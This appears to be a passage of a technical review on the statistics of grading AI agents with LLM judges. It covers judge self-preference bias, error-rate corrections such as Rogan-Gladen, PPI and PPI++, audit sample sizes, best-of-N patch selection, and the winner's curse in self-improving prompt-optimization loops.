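A judge that preferred work by models from its own company would create a differential error in their favour. Bodhwani and colleagues looked for this by comparing the scores that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave to the same conversations. Opus generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points (out of 7) larger when the agent was a Claude model.

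The paper attributes the 0.75-point gap to Opus favouring its own family, but the comparison can't rule out that GPT-5.5 caused it by scoring Claude agents too low or OpenAI agents too high. Opus also gave its three highest average scores to the three OpenAI configurations, which ranked third, seventh and ninth by reward. The two best agents by reward were both Claude configurations, and Opus ranked them fourth and sixth.

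Li's evidence is mixed too. On AgentRewardBench, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. However, the average gap across all 15 evaluators was 5.0 points, so the Claude judge was hardly more lenient toward Claude than the rest were. A Llama-based judge was stricter with Llama's failures, and a Qwen-based one was more likely to recognise Qwen's successes. On τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, favoured Claude.

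Any preference for a judge's own model family therefore seems small or inconsistent in these studies, and hard to separate from differences in the agents' ability and habits. It could still affect a decision based on a fixed pass mark. An extra 0.75 points could lift an agent from 4.5 to 5.25, above a pass mark of 5, even if the ranking stayed the same. So Bodhwani and colleagues recommend using a judge from another company to set the pass mark when the main judge and the agent come from the same company.

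## Correcting judged scores with a labelled sample

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can undo their effect on a score. The evaluator estimates these rates from a labelled sample, which is a set of outputs that have both a judge verdict and a reference label. But the reference labels alone could also be used to estimate the resolve rate directly, so a correction is worth using only if it gives a more precise estimate from the same labels.

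### Inverting the judged-rate formula

The judged rate is q = FPR + J × p, where p is the true resolve rate. Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the first section's example of 100 patches, the judged rate was 0.70, the FPR was 0.40 and J was 0.50. The formula gives (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.60, which is the true resolve rate.

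The accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurately the error rates are measured. Suppose an agent resolves 60% of its tasks and GPT-6 Sol judges it with its median rates on coding patches, a TPR of 0.778 and an FPR of 0.40. The judged rate is 0.627, and the formula correctly returns 60%. If the FPR measured on the labelled sample is 0.45 instead, J falls from 0.378 to 0.328 and the estimate becomes (0.627 − 0.45) / 0.328, or about 54%, which is 6 points too low. Measuring an FPR of 40% to within 5 points takes about 370 labelled incorrect patches.

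A weaker judge makes this worse, because the formula divides every error in the judged rate by J. At a J of 0.2, a 2-point error becomes a 10-point error. The estimate can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and evaluators then usually set it to 0% or 100%. If J is 0, the estimate is undefined.

### An interval that includes the judge's uncertainty

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the corrected score. Leaving out some small adjustments, the 95% margin of error is

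(1.96 / J) × √( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ )

Here, n is the number of tasks with only a judge's verdict, m₀ is the number of labelled incorrect outputs, and m₁ is the number of labelled correct ones. The three terms under the square root come from uncertainty in the judged rate, the FPR and the TPR. Running the judge on more tasks shrinks only the term for the judged rate. The full version of the interval adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data used to estimate each of the FPR and the TPR, and about two of each to the data for the judged rate. This makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

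In simulations with 1,000 judged tasks and 200 labels, this interval contained the true resolve rate about 95% of the time at every rate Lee and colleagues tried.

They also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between correct and incorrect outputs. For a fairly accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √(FPR / FNR)

With an FPR of 0.30, an FNR of 0.10 and 200 labels, the best split is about 127 incorrect and 73 correct outputs at a judged rate of 50%, and about 60 incorrect and 140 correct at a judged rate of 80%. The evaluator first labels a small pilot sample, such as ten outputs of each kind, to get rough error rates for the formula. Evaluators don't know whether an output is correct until they label it, so this method works best when a set of labelled outputs already exists.

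Lee and colleagues' example is somewhat optimistic about how many labels are needed. With the same judge, they find that about 200 labels shorten the interval to below 10 points. But the judged rate in their example is 30%, equal to the FPR, so the corrected score is 0% and the interval is cut off at zero, which makes it shorter. At a judged rate of 70%, the formula above gives a length of about 16 points for 200 labels split equally, and shortening it to 10 points would take about 540 labels.

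The correction can also be less precise than using the labels alone. Suppose a judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs and grades an unlimited number of tasks. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that the judge must be right more than 85% of the time (a J of about 0.71) before the correction has any advantage. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough for the correction to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval. On the pairs of coding-agent versions that Li compared, the three judges had a median J of only 0.19 to 0.38.

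### Starting from the labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the judge differently. Instead of estimating the TPR and FPR, it measures how far the judge's overall score is off in a random sample and subtracts that amount:

1. Run the judge on every task.
2. Choose some of the tasks at random and obtain reference labels for them.
3. On the labelled tasks, subtract the share that is correct from the share that the judge accepts.
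4. Subtract this difference from the judged rate on the remaining tasks.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,100 tasks and labels the outputs of 100 of them. In the labelled sample, 55 outputs are correct and the judge accepts 66, so the judge's score is 11 points too high. The judge accepts 70% of the other 1,000 outputs. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the 11 points from 70%, which gives an estimate of 59%.

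The same calculation can start from the labelled share, 55%. The judge accepted 4 points fewer outputs in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the agent did slightly worse on the sampled tasks than on the rest. PPI adds the full 4 points. But the judge makes mistakes, so part of that gap may be noise. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a weight, λ, that determines how much of the gap to add:

estimate = h + λ × (q − qₛ)

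Here, h is the share of the labelled sample that is correct, qₛ is the judged rate in that sample, and q is the judged rate on the other tasks. A weight of 0 leaves the judge's scores out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI.

Any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate. Because the evaluator chose the labelled tasks at random, q and qₛ are equal on average, and the added term averages zero whatever mistakes the judge makes. The weight affects only the precision of the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the best weight for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts:

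λ = n/(n + m) × J × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

m is the number of labelled tasks and n is the number of unlabelled tasks. In this example, the judge's J is 0.50, the true rate is 60% and the judged rate is 70%, so the best weight is about 0.52. The estimate is then 55% + 0.52 × 4 points, or about 57%. A real evaluator doesn't know p or J and has to estimate the weight from the labelled sample.

As J approaches zero, so does the weight PPI++ gives the judged scores, and its estimate relies increasingly on the labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimate instead divides by J, however small it gets. The next table shows how much this difference matters for an agent that resolves 60% of its tasks, assuming GPT-6 Sol's median error rates, 200 random labels and unlimited judged tasks.

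| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Labels only | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±16.4 points |
| PPI | ±7.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.3 points |

With this judge, both Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI are less precise than ignoring it. PPI++ is slightly more precise.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found the same order among the three corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers labelled a random 10% of the votes in each of three model comparisons (41 to 49 labels per comparison). The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. An interval 0.96 wide covers almost every possible win rate. However, the standard formula gives a width of only 0.23 to 0.26 for the labels alone, so the judges may not have helped at all. PPI++ can't do worse than the labels alone in large samples, but with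 fewer than 50 labels its weight is uncertain.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method for small samples. It estimates the score, TPR and FPR together by choosing the values that best fit all the data, while keeping the TPR and FPR within ranges that the labelled sample makes plausible. This prevents unrealistic estimates of the two rates, but introduces some bias if the true rates lie outside those ranges.

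The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, which means the typical error fell by less than 5%. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and corrected each group separately reduced the squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

### The limit on label savings

A judge makes each label more informative, but only up to a limit that depends on how closely its verdicts track the labels. If ρ is the correlation between the two, PPI++ with the best weight and unlimited judged tasks makes each label worth

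1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Li credits this limit to the research on PPI++ and to Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025). For yes-or-no verdicts,

ρ² = J² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

With GPT-6 Sol's median rates and an agent that resolves 60% of its tasks, ρ² is about 0.15. Each label combined with the judge's scores then gives as much information as about 1.17 labels alone, so the evaluator needs about 15% fewer labels. Halving the number of labels would require a judge with a ρ of about 0.71.

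The formula also limits the gain from a judge that is no more accurate than the agent it grades. Suppose the judge is better than guessing, but its share of wrong verdicts is at least as large as the agent's share of failed tasks. Each label used with the judge is then worth at most 2p labels used alone. Since p can't exceed 1, the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

For example, take an agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks and a judge that gives 20 wrong verdicts. In the best case, all 20 errors are rejections of correct outputs. The judge then accepts 60 outputs, its J is 0.75, and ρ² is 0.375. Each label gives as much precision as 1.6 labels would without the judge, so 37.5% fewer labels are needed. This limit may matter most for the newest agents, because there may be no judge clearly more capable than they are.

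### Reusing error rates from another agent

PPI++ requires labels for every agent because its correction depends on a random sample of that agent's outputs. The Rogan-Gladen estimate seems to avoid this requirement. An evaluator could measure the judge's TPR and FPR on the old version of an agent and use them to correct the score of each new version, a method called transported calibration.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate works even when the share of correct outputs differs between the labelled data and the data being scored, as long as the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both. In their simulations, 50% of the outputs being scored were correct, while the share in the labelled data ranged from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed accurate because the TPR and FPR don't depend on how many outputs are correct, but PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed.

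The assumption fails when the judge's error rates depend on the agent. The new version's judged rate then includes the differential component d, so it equals FPR + J × p + d, with the old version's FPR and J. Putting this into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives

estimate = p + d / J

The correction removes attenuation but divides the differential component, d, by J. In the invented example from the previous section, the true resolve rate rose from 60% to 62%, J was 0.38 and d was about 5 points, so the judged gain was 5.8 points. Transported calibration puts the new version at about 75%, a gain of 15 points. The correction therefore raises the error in the gain from about 4 points to 13.

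Li tested this on the 20 pairs of coding-agent versions. He measured each judge's error rates on the old version and used them to correct the new version's score. The average error in the difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

| Judge | Average error, raw scores | Average error, transported calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
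| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected score fell below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to cut it off at that limit. Claude Opus 5.5, which judged only part of the sample, did much better, though its average error still rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

Sampling noise explains some of the increase, because the formula also divides noise by J. Li repeated the analysis with simulated judges that treated every agent alike. Transported calibration increased their average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges, and none of the 200 simulations reached 5.2. Most of the increase therefore came from differences in how the real judges treated the two versions.

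Li estimated the uncertainty in the factor of 5.2 with a bootstrap, which repeated the calculation on 2,000 random redraws of the tasks. In 24.6% of the redraws, at least one old version had a J of zero or less, which left the correction undefined, so Li excluded those redraws entirely. The published interval is therefore based only on the remaining redraws.

### Shared calibration and the wrong winner

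In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler found that using the same judge error rates to correct two models' scores can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen.

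| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judged scores | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

With shared error rates, both intervals excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been sure that Qwen was better. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the intervals were more than 95 points wide. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead. PPI++ should be right on average when the labelled questions are chosen at random, so the particular questions in this sample may partly explain the overstatement.

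The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model's answers and checking whether the difference could be zero before using the same error rates for both models. That check requires labels for both models, so sharing error rates saves much less labelling.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee an accurate correction either. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, and the models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

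Sharing labels in PPI++ instead doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that a shared sample gives an unbiased estimate only if λ is 1/J, and with that weight PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

### Auditing both versions on the same tasks

In a paired audit, the evaluator draws a random sample of tasks and obtains reference labels for both versions on each one. PPI++ then works on differences:

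estimated gain = gain in the labelled sample + λ × (judged gain on all tasks − judged gain in the sample)

Suppose the new version solves 3 more tasks than the old one in a labelled sample of 100. The judged gain is 6 points on that sample and 8 points on the full benchmark. With a weight of 0.2 on the difference between the judged gains, the estimated gain is 3 + 0.2 × (8 − 6) = 3.4 points. Judge bias towards the new version, however large, does not bias this estimate, because it raises both judged gains by the same amount on average and cancels in the subtraction.

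Li simulated such audits by revealing the labels for only some tasks. The table gives the average width of the 95% interval in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Sampled tasks | Labels only | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80 | 14.9 | 19.8 | 14.2 |
| AgentRewardBench | 80 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 13.8 |
| τ-bench, retail | 40 | 17.3 | not given | 16.7 |

On SWE-bench, PPI++ narrowed the interval by only about 5%. The audits were reliable, since at 80 tasks about 94% of the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference, compared with 80% of the intervals based only on the judge. But a 14-point interval is too wide to settle most of these comparisons, because half of the versions were less than 5 points apart.

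Judges help less with a comparison than with a single score because two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves few tasks that can separate them. If the judge treats both versions alike and each version's results and errors vary by the same amount, then

extra value for a comparison = extra value for a single score × (1 − r) / (1 − rₑ)

The judge's extra value is the amount by which each label's worth exceeds one label. r is the correlation between the two versions' results across tasks, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. For the coding agents, r was typically about 0.61. If the judge's errors were uncorrelated (rₑ = 0), its extra value for a comparison would be 39% of its extra value for scoring one agent. The measured median was 47%. On average, each label was worth 1.08 labels in a comparison and 1.13 when scoring one agent.

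Li also tried averaging the verdicts of three judges, which raised the value of each label from 1.08 to 1.145 but required three times as many judge calls. When Li sampled more of the tasks on which the judge gave the two versions different verdicts, the interval was 15.0 points wide, slightly wider than with labels alone.

### Steps and sample sizes

Combining Li's guidance with Fiedler's reporting checklist gives the following procedure:

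1. Decide what counts as success and obtain labels that measure it, since the audit will inherit any errors in the labels.
2. Run the judge on both versions for every task in the benchmark.
3. Draw the audit sample at random, without looking at the verdicts.
4. Obtain a label for both versions on every sampled task.
5. Estimate the gain with PPI++ and report its interval. With fewer than about 40 tasks, the interval tends to be too narrow, partly because the weight comes from the same few labels. A separate pilot sample can supply the weight.
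6. Report the judge's TPR and FPR for each version, with intervals, so that readers can see whether it treated them differently.

The size of the sample depends mainly on the gap the evaluator wants to detect. Li's formula for the number of tasks is

n = 1 / ( 1/N + Δ² / (7.85 × S² × (1 − ρ²)) )

N is the number of tasks in the benchmark, Δ is the true gap, and ρ is the correlation between the judged and true differences. Without a judge, ρ is zero. S² is roughly the share of tasks on which the versions' results differ, minus Δ². The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

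The next table applies the formula to two versions whose results differ on 25% of tasks. It uses a ρ of 0.21, the median for the coding judges.

| True gap | 500-task benchmark, labels only | 500-task benchmark, with judge | Future tasks, labels only | Future tasks, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 39 | 37 | 42 | 40 |
| 10 points | 138 | 133 | 189 | 180 |
| 5 points | 305 | 299 | 778 | 742 |
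| 2 points | 454 | 452 | 4,898 | 4,676 |

The benchmark columns are about which version is better on those 500 tasks, while the other columns are about which will be better on new tasks of the same kind. Labelling all 500 tasks would settle the first question. For the second, 500 tasks are too few to detect a 5-point gap reliably, with or without a judge.

A better judge would further reduce the number of benchmark tasks needed to detect the 5-point gap. With a ρ of 0.46, the median on AgentRewardBench, the number would fall from 305 to 276. Li concludes that a judge is mainly useful for deciding which comparisons to audit.

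If the benchmark has tests, the evaluator can run them on every task. The savings from a judge matter more when experts must label the outputs. At one hour per output, auditing both versions on 305 tasks would take 610 hours, and a typical coding judge would save 12 of those hours.

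## Selecting the top-scoring candidate under grader noise

Developers also use judges' scores to choose between candidates. An agent may write several patches for one issue and submit the one the judge scores highest, or a program may rewrite an agent's instructions many times and keep the highest-scoring version. Picking the top scorer makes a judge's errors more harmful, because a candidate whose score is too high by mistake is more likely to be picked.

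### Drawing patches until the judge accepts one

Suppose an agent keeps writing patches for an issue until the judge accepts one, and each patch has a probability p of being correct. The accepted patch is then correct with probability

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The judge's precision is the share of the patches it accepts that are correct. With GPT-6 Sol's median rates on coding patches (a TPR of 0.778 and an FPR of 0.40), precision is about 45% when 30% of candidate patches are correct (p = 0.30). Generating more patches can't raise it, because each one has to pass the same judge.

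If the agent has only N attempts, the judge may reject them all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability that the agent submits a correct patch:

precision × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

Here, a is the probability that the judge accepts a single attempt, which is 51% in this example. The formula assumes the attempts are independent and counts an issue with no accepted patch as a failure.

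| Attempts | At least one patch is correct | Judge accepts at least one | Submitted patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 51% | 23% |
| 2 | 51% | 76% | 35% |
| 4 | 76% | 94% | 43% |
| 8 | 94% | 99.7% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 45% |

With eight attempts, the agent almost always writes at least one correct patch, but the patch it submits is correct less than half the time. If the judge that selected the patch also graded it, the reported score would be 99.7%.

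With only one attempt, the judge lowers the agent's success rate because it rejects some correct patches and the agent has nothing else to submit. Iyengar found the same effect in public data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. Submitting every first attempt resolved 32.5% of issues, while submitting only those a model-based judge scored above 0.5 resolved 25.1%. Iyengar also used a small labelled sample to choose the pass mark, which resulted in no judge for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two and a stricter one for four or more.

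The table also assumes that every issue is equally hard. If 60% of the agent's attempts succeed on half of the issues and none succeed on the rest, p still averages 0.30, but the ceiling falls to about 37%. On an issue the agent can't solve, this judge will eventually accept a wrong patch.

For a given p, the ceiling depends on the ratio of FPR to TPR, not on the Youden index (J). A very strict judge with a TPR of 0.20 and an FPR of 0.02 has a J of only 0.18, but its ceiling in this example is 81%. The agent would need many more attempts to get a patch accepted, but with 16 attempts it would still submit a correct patch 57% of the time. A judge that is poor at estimating resolve rates can therefore be good at choosing patches.

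Asking more judges raises the ceiling only if it increases the TPR by a larger factor than the FPR. Iyengar tested this with a pool of eight judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The extra calls didn't help because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine calls instead of one improved the final success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

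### When test suites choose the patch

Test suites impose the same kind of ceiling. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests and used a much larger set of tests to check which of those were correct.

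A larger share of the weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong. For some weaker models, that share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts, because models solved easy problems within a few tries and later attempts went to hard problems, where a solution that passed was more likely to be wrong.

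Stroebl and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that the tests accepted. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The models are old, but the calculation applies to any grader that sometimes accepts bad work.

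These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that judges accept more failures from stronger agents. Iyengar found that pattern on HumanEval too, where the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, which can fall even as the tests accept a larger share of wrong solutions.

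For example, if a strong model gets 90 of 100 solutions right and the tests accept 31% of the other 10, about 3% of its accepted solutions are wrong. If a weak model gets 10 right and the tests accept 1.5% of the other 90, about 12% of its accepted solutions are wrong.

Unlike a test suite, a judge that gives scores has an adjustable pass mark. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 trained scorers. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 scorers accepted more wrong answers from the stronger model. When he set a separate pass mark for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 scorers accepted more wrong answers from the stronger model, about as many as chance would produce. Setting those pass marks requires labelled answers from each model.

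### Submitting the highest-scoring patch

An agent can submit the patch with the highest score instead of any patch the judge accepts. Iyengar found that when the agent had two or more attempts, this resolved more SWE-bench Verified issues than any pass mark he tried. With many attempts, success depends much more on how often the judge is right about the patches it scores highest than on its accuracy on the rest.

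*SWE-RM* describes a model trained for this purpose. It reads an agent's whole trajectory and predicts whether the agent resolved the issue, without running any tests. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers YES and NO:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The training data consisted of trajectories by Qwen and Claude models, labeled by running tests. The researchers ran each agent 32 times on every issue in SWE-bench Verified and submitted the highest-scoring attempt. This raised the resolve rate from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

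Selection does not always help. The researchers also tried four earlier methods, two that used generated tests and two that used trained scorers. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, the best of these reached 67.6%, while the other three scored 65.0% to 66.2%, worse than a single attempt. Choosing among 32 attempts gives a judge 32 chances to overrate a wrong patch. Versions of the new scorer trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse patches as the number of attempts grew.

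The scorer's context limit also mattered. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and selection raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's resolve rate to just 67.4%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and the resolve rate reached 74.4%.

A scorer that is good at picking the best attempt may still score the others inaccurately, which matters in training because training uses every score, not just the highest. Two early scorers improved the resolve rate by similar amounts, but the one that added 4.7 points had an AUC of 0.764, while the one that added 4.5 had an AUC of 0.669. When the researchers used each to reward an agent during training, the agent improved steadily with the first, but training collapsed with the second. An agent trained with both the final scorer and test results reached a resolve rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests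 alone.

The gains in *SWE-RM* may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the training recipe by comparing versions of the scorer on SWE-bench Verified, which they also used to report the results. This probably explains only a small part of the improvement, since the benchmark has 500 issues and the gains are 8 to 10 points. On a smaller benchmark, it could explain the whole improvement.

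### The winner's curse

Four equally good versions of an agent will usually get different scores on 16 tasks by chance. The version with the highest score will look better than it is. This effect, called the winner's curse, occurs even if the grader never makes a mistake.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems that improve themselves by repeating a keep-if-better step:

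1. A model proposes several changes to the current version, such as new wordings of its instructions.
2. The system scores each candidate and the current version on the same tasks, the selection set.
3. It subtracts the current version's score from each candidate's score to get the measured gains.
4. If the largest measured gain is positive, that candidate replaces the current version. Otherwise, the current version stays.

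Their selection model splits each measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + candidate's own error

The shared error arises because all the candidates are compared with the same current version on the same tasks. If the current version scored low by chance on those tasks, every candidate looks better than it is. The shared error doesn't affect which candidate comes first, and it averages zero on a new selection set. A candidate's own error affects the order, so the winner will usually be one whose own error was favourable.

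The true gains vary between candidates with a standard deviation of s, and the variance of a candidate's own error is

e² = v / n

where n is the number of tasks and v is half the per-task variance of the difference between two candidates. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the measured gains of the candidates, leaving out the shared error, have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²). The share of their variance that reflects true differences is h² = s²/σ². The winner's measured gain is then too high by an average of

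overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The winner's measured gain is on average σ × κ above the average candidate's, but only the share h² of that lead is real.

For example, suppose four candidates have true gains with a standard deviation of 3 points, and v is 0.05, which means that two candidates get different results on about 10% of tasks. With 16 tasks, e is 5.6 points, σ is 6.3 points and h² is 0.22.

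| Tasks in the selection set | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.5 points | 1.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 64 | 4.2 points | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 256 | 3.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.6 points |

A larger selection set reduces the overstatement in the top candidate's score and also leads to better choices of candidate. Trying more candidates increases the overstatement, which would be about 8.7 points with 16 candidates and 16 tasks.

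The formula describes the best-scoring candidate before the system decides whether to keep it. Keeping only positive measured gains adds more bias when most changes are harmful. If the only candidate is truly worse by one standard error, it will still show a gain about 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured gain is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

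Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. The language models had to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77), or solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each generation, the Qwen model saw four of its mistakes and proposed four new instructions. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 items not used in the selection.

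The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was only one sentence long. After that, most rewrites were harmful. Depending on the model and task, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the current instruction.

The main study followed a written plan fixed before the first run. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each size of selection set. The table shows the results after 20 generations when the loop kept any candidate with a positive measured gain.

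| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Score too high by, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Score too high by, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 items in the selection set, final scores were 13 to 20 points above true accuracy; with 256, they were 1 to 5 points above. On Banking77, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points with 16 items, while true accuracy fell slightly. The larger set produced better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

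The selection model accurately predicted the average overstatement for changes that the loops kept in the first generation. With 16 items, it predicted 9.0 points after accounting for the rule that the measured gain must be positive, and the actual average was 9.1. It was much less accurate for individual combinations of model and task. For the smaller model, it predicted 5.9 points on TREC and 7.0 on Banking77, but the actual overstatements were 1.9 and 12.9.

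The loops no longer fit the model after the first generation because they reused the same items. Suppose the current version's score on those items is 10 points too high. A new candidate whose score isn't inflated needs a true gain of more than 10 points to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It could protect a loop from harmful changes, but it could also block small improvements by keeping a version with an inflated score in place.

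Drawing a new selection set in every generation would avoid lock-in, but it did not help in the one setting where the researchers tried it. With new sets, the loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This evidence is weak because the comparison had only three runs of each kind.

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from a competent instruction. With 16 items, its score on TREC rose by an average of 14.8 points while its true accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 items, the score rose by 6.0 points and true accuracy rose by 4.6 points. The researchers added four of the eight runs after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined result as exploratory.

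### Two prompt optimizers

GEPA and MIPROv2 are programs that search automatically for better instructions. GEPA has a model study mistakes and write new instructions, builds a pool of candidates, and returns the one with the best score on a fixed selection set. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions at the start, then searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with selection sets of 16 and 256 items. The table compares the gain in selection score with the true gain on held-out items, in percentage points.

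| Optimizer and task | Score gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Score gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's true gains were about the same with either selection set. All its runs in the table had the same budget of 1,000 evaluations, so it could try many more candidates with the smaller set. The extra search seems to have made up for the noisier choices, but it also made it more likely that a candidate would score high by luck. In longer runs on TREC, the overstatement with 16 items reached 26.5 points.

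MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions with both selection sets, so its results better isolate the effect of the set. On TREC, the larger set doubled the true gain. These results do not contradict the published results for GEPA, which come from separate test sets.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang compared the simple rule of keeping any change with a positive measured gain with three rules that required stronger evidence. When the selection set had 16 items, all three stricter rules gave lower final accuracy than the simple rule, even though they seem sensible if most changes are harmful and small gains are mostly luck. The table shows the difference for each rule.

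| Rule | When the loop keeps the best candidate | Difference in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Select-then-confirm | It wins on half of the items and also beats the current version on the other half | −1.6 points |
| Bayes gate | Its estimated true gain is positive, based on pilot runs that show how often changes help | −2.1 points |
| McNemar's test | It beats the current version by a statistically significant margin | −7.4 and −12.3 points on TREC |

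The first two differences are averages over all four combinations of model and task, and neither is statistically significant. They are not evidence that the stricter rules helped, and using McNemar's test clearly hurt performance on TREC. With 16 items, few real improvements are large enough to be significant, so the loop rejected most of them.

The Bayes gate did better than the simple rule on single decisions with new items. With 16 items, the simple rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the gate raised it by 0.28, mainly because the gate accepted far fewer changes. The gate's advantage disappeared over whole runs, perhaps because lock-in was already blocking many changes.

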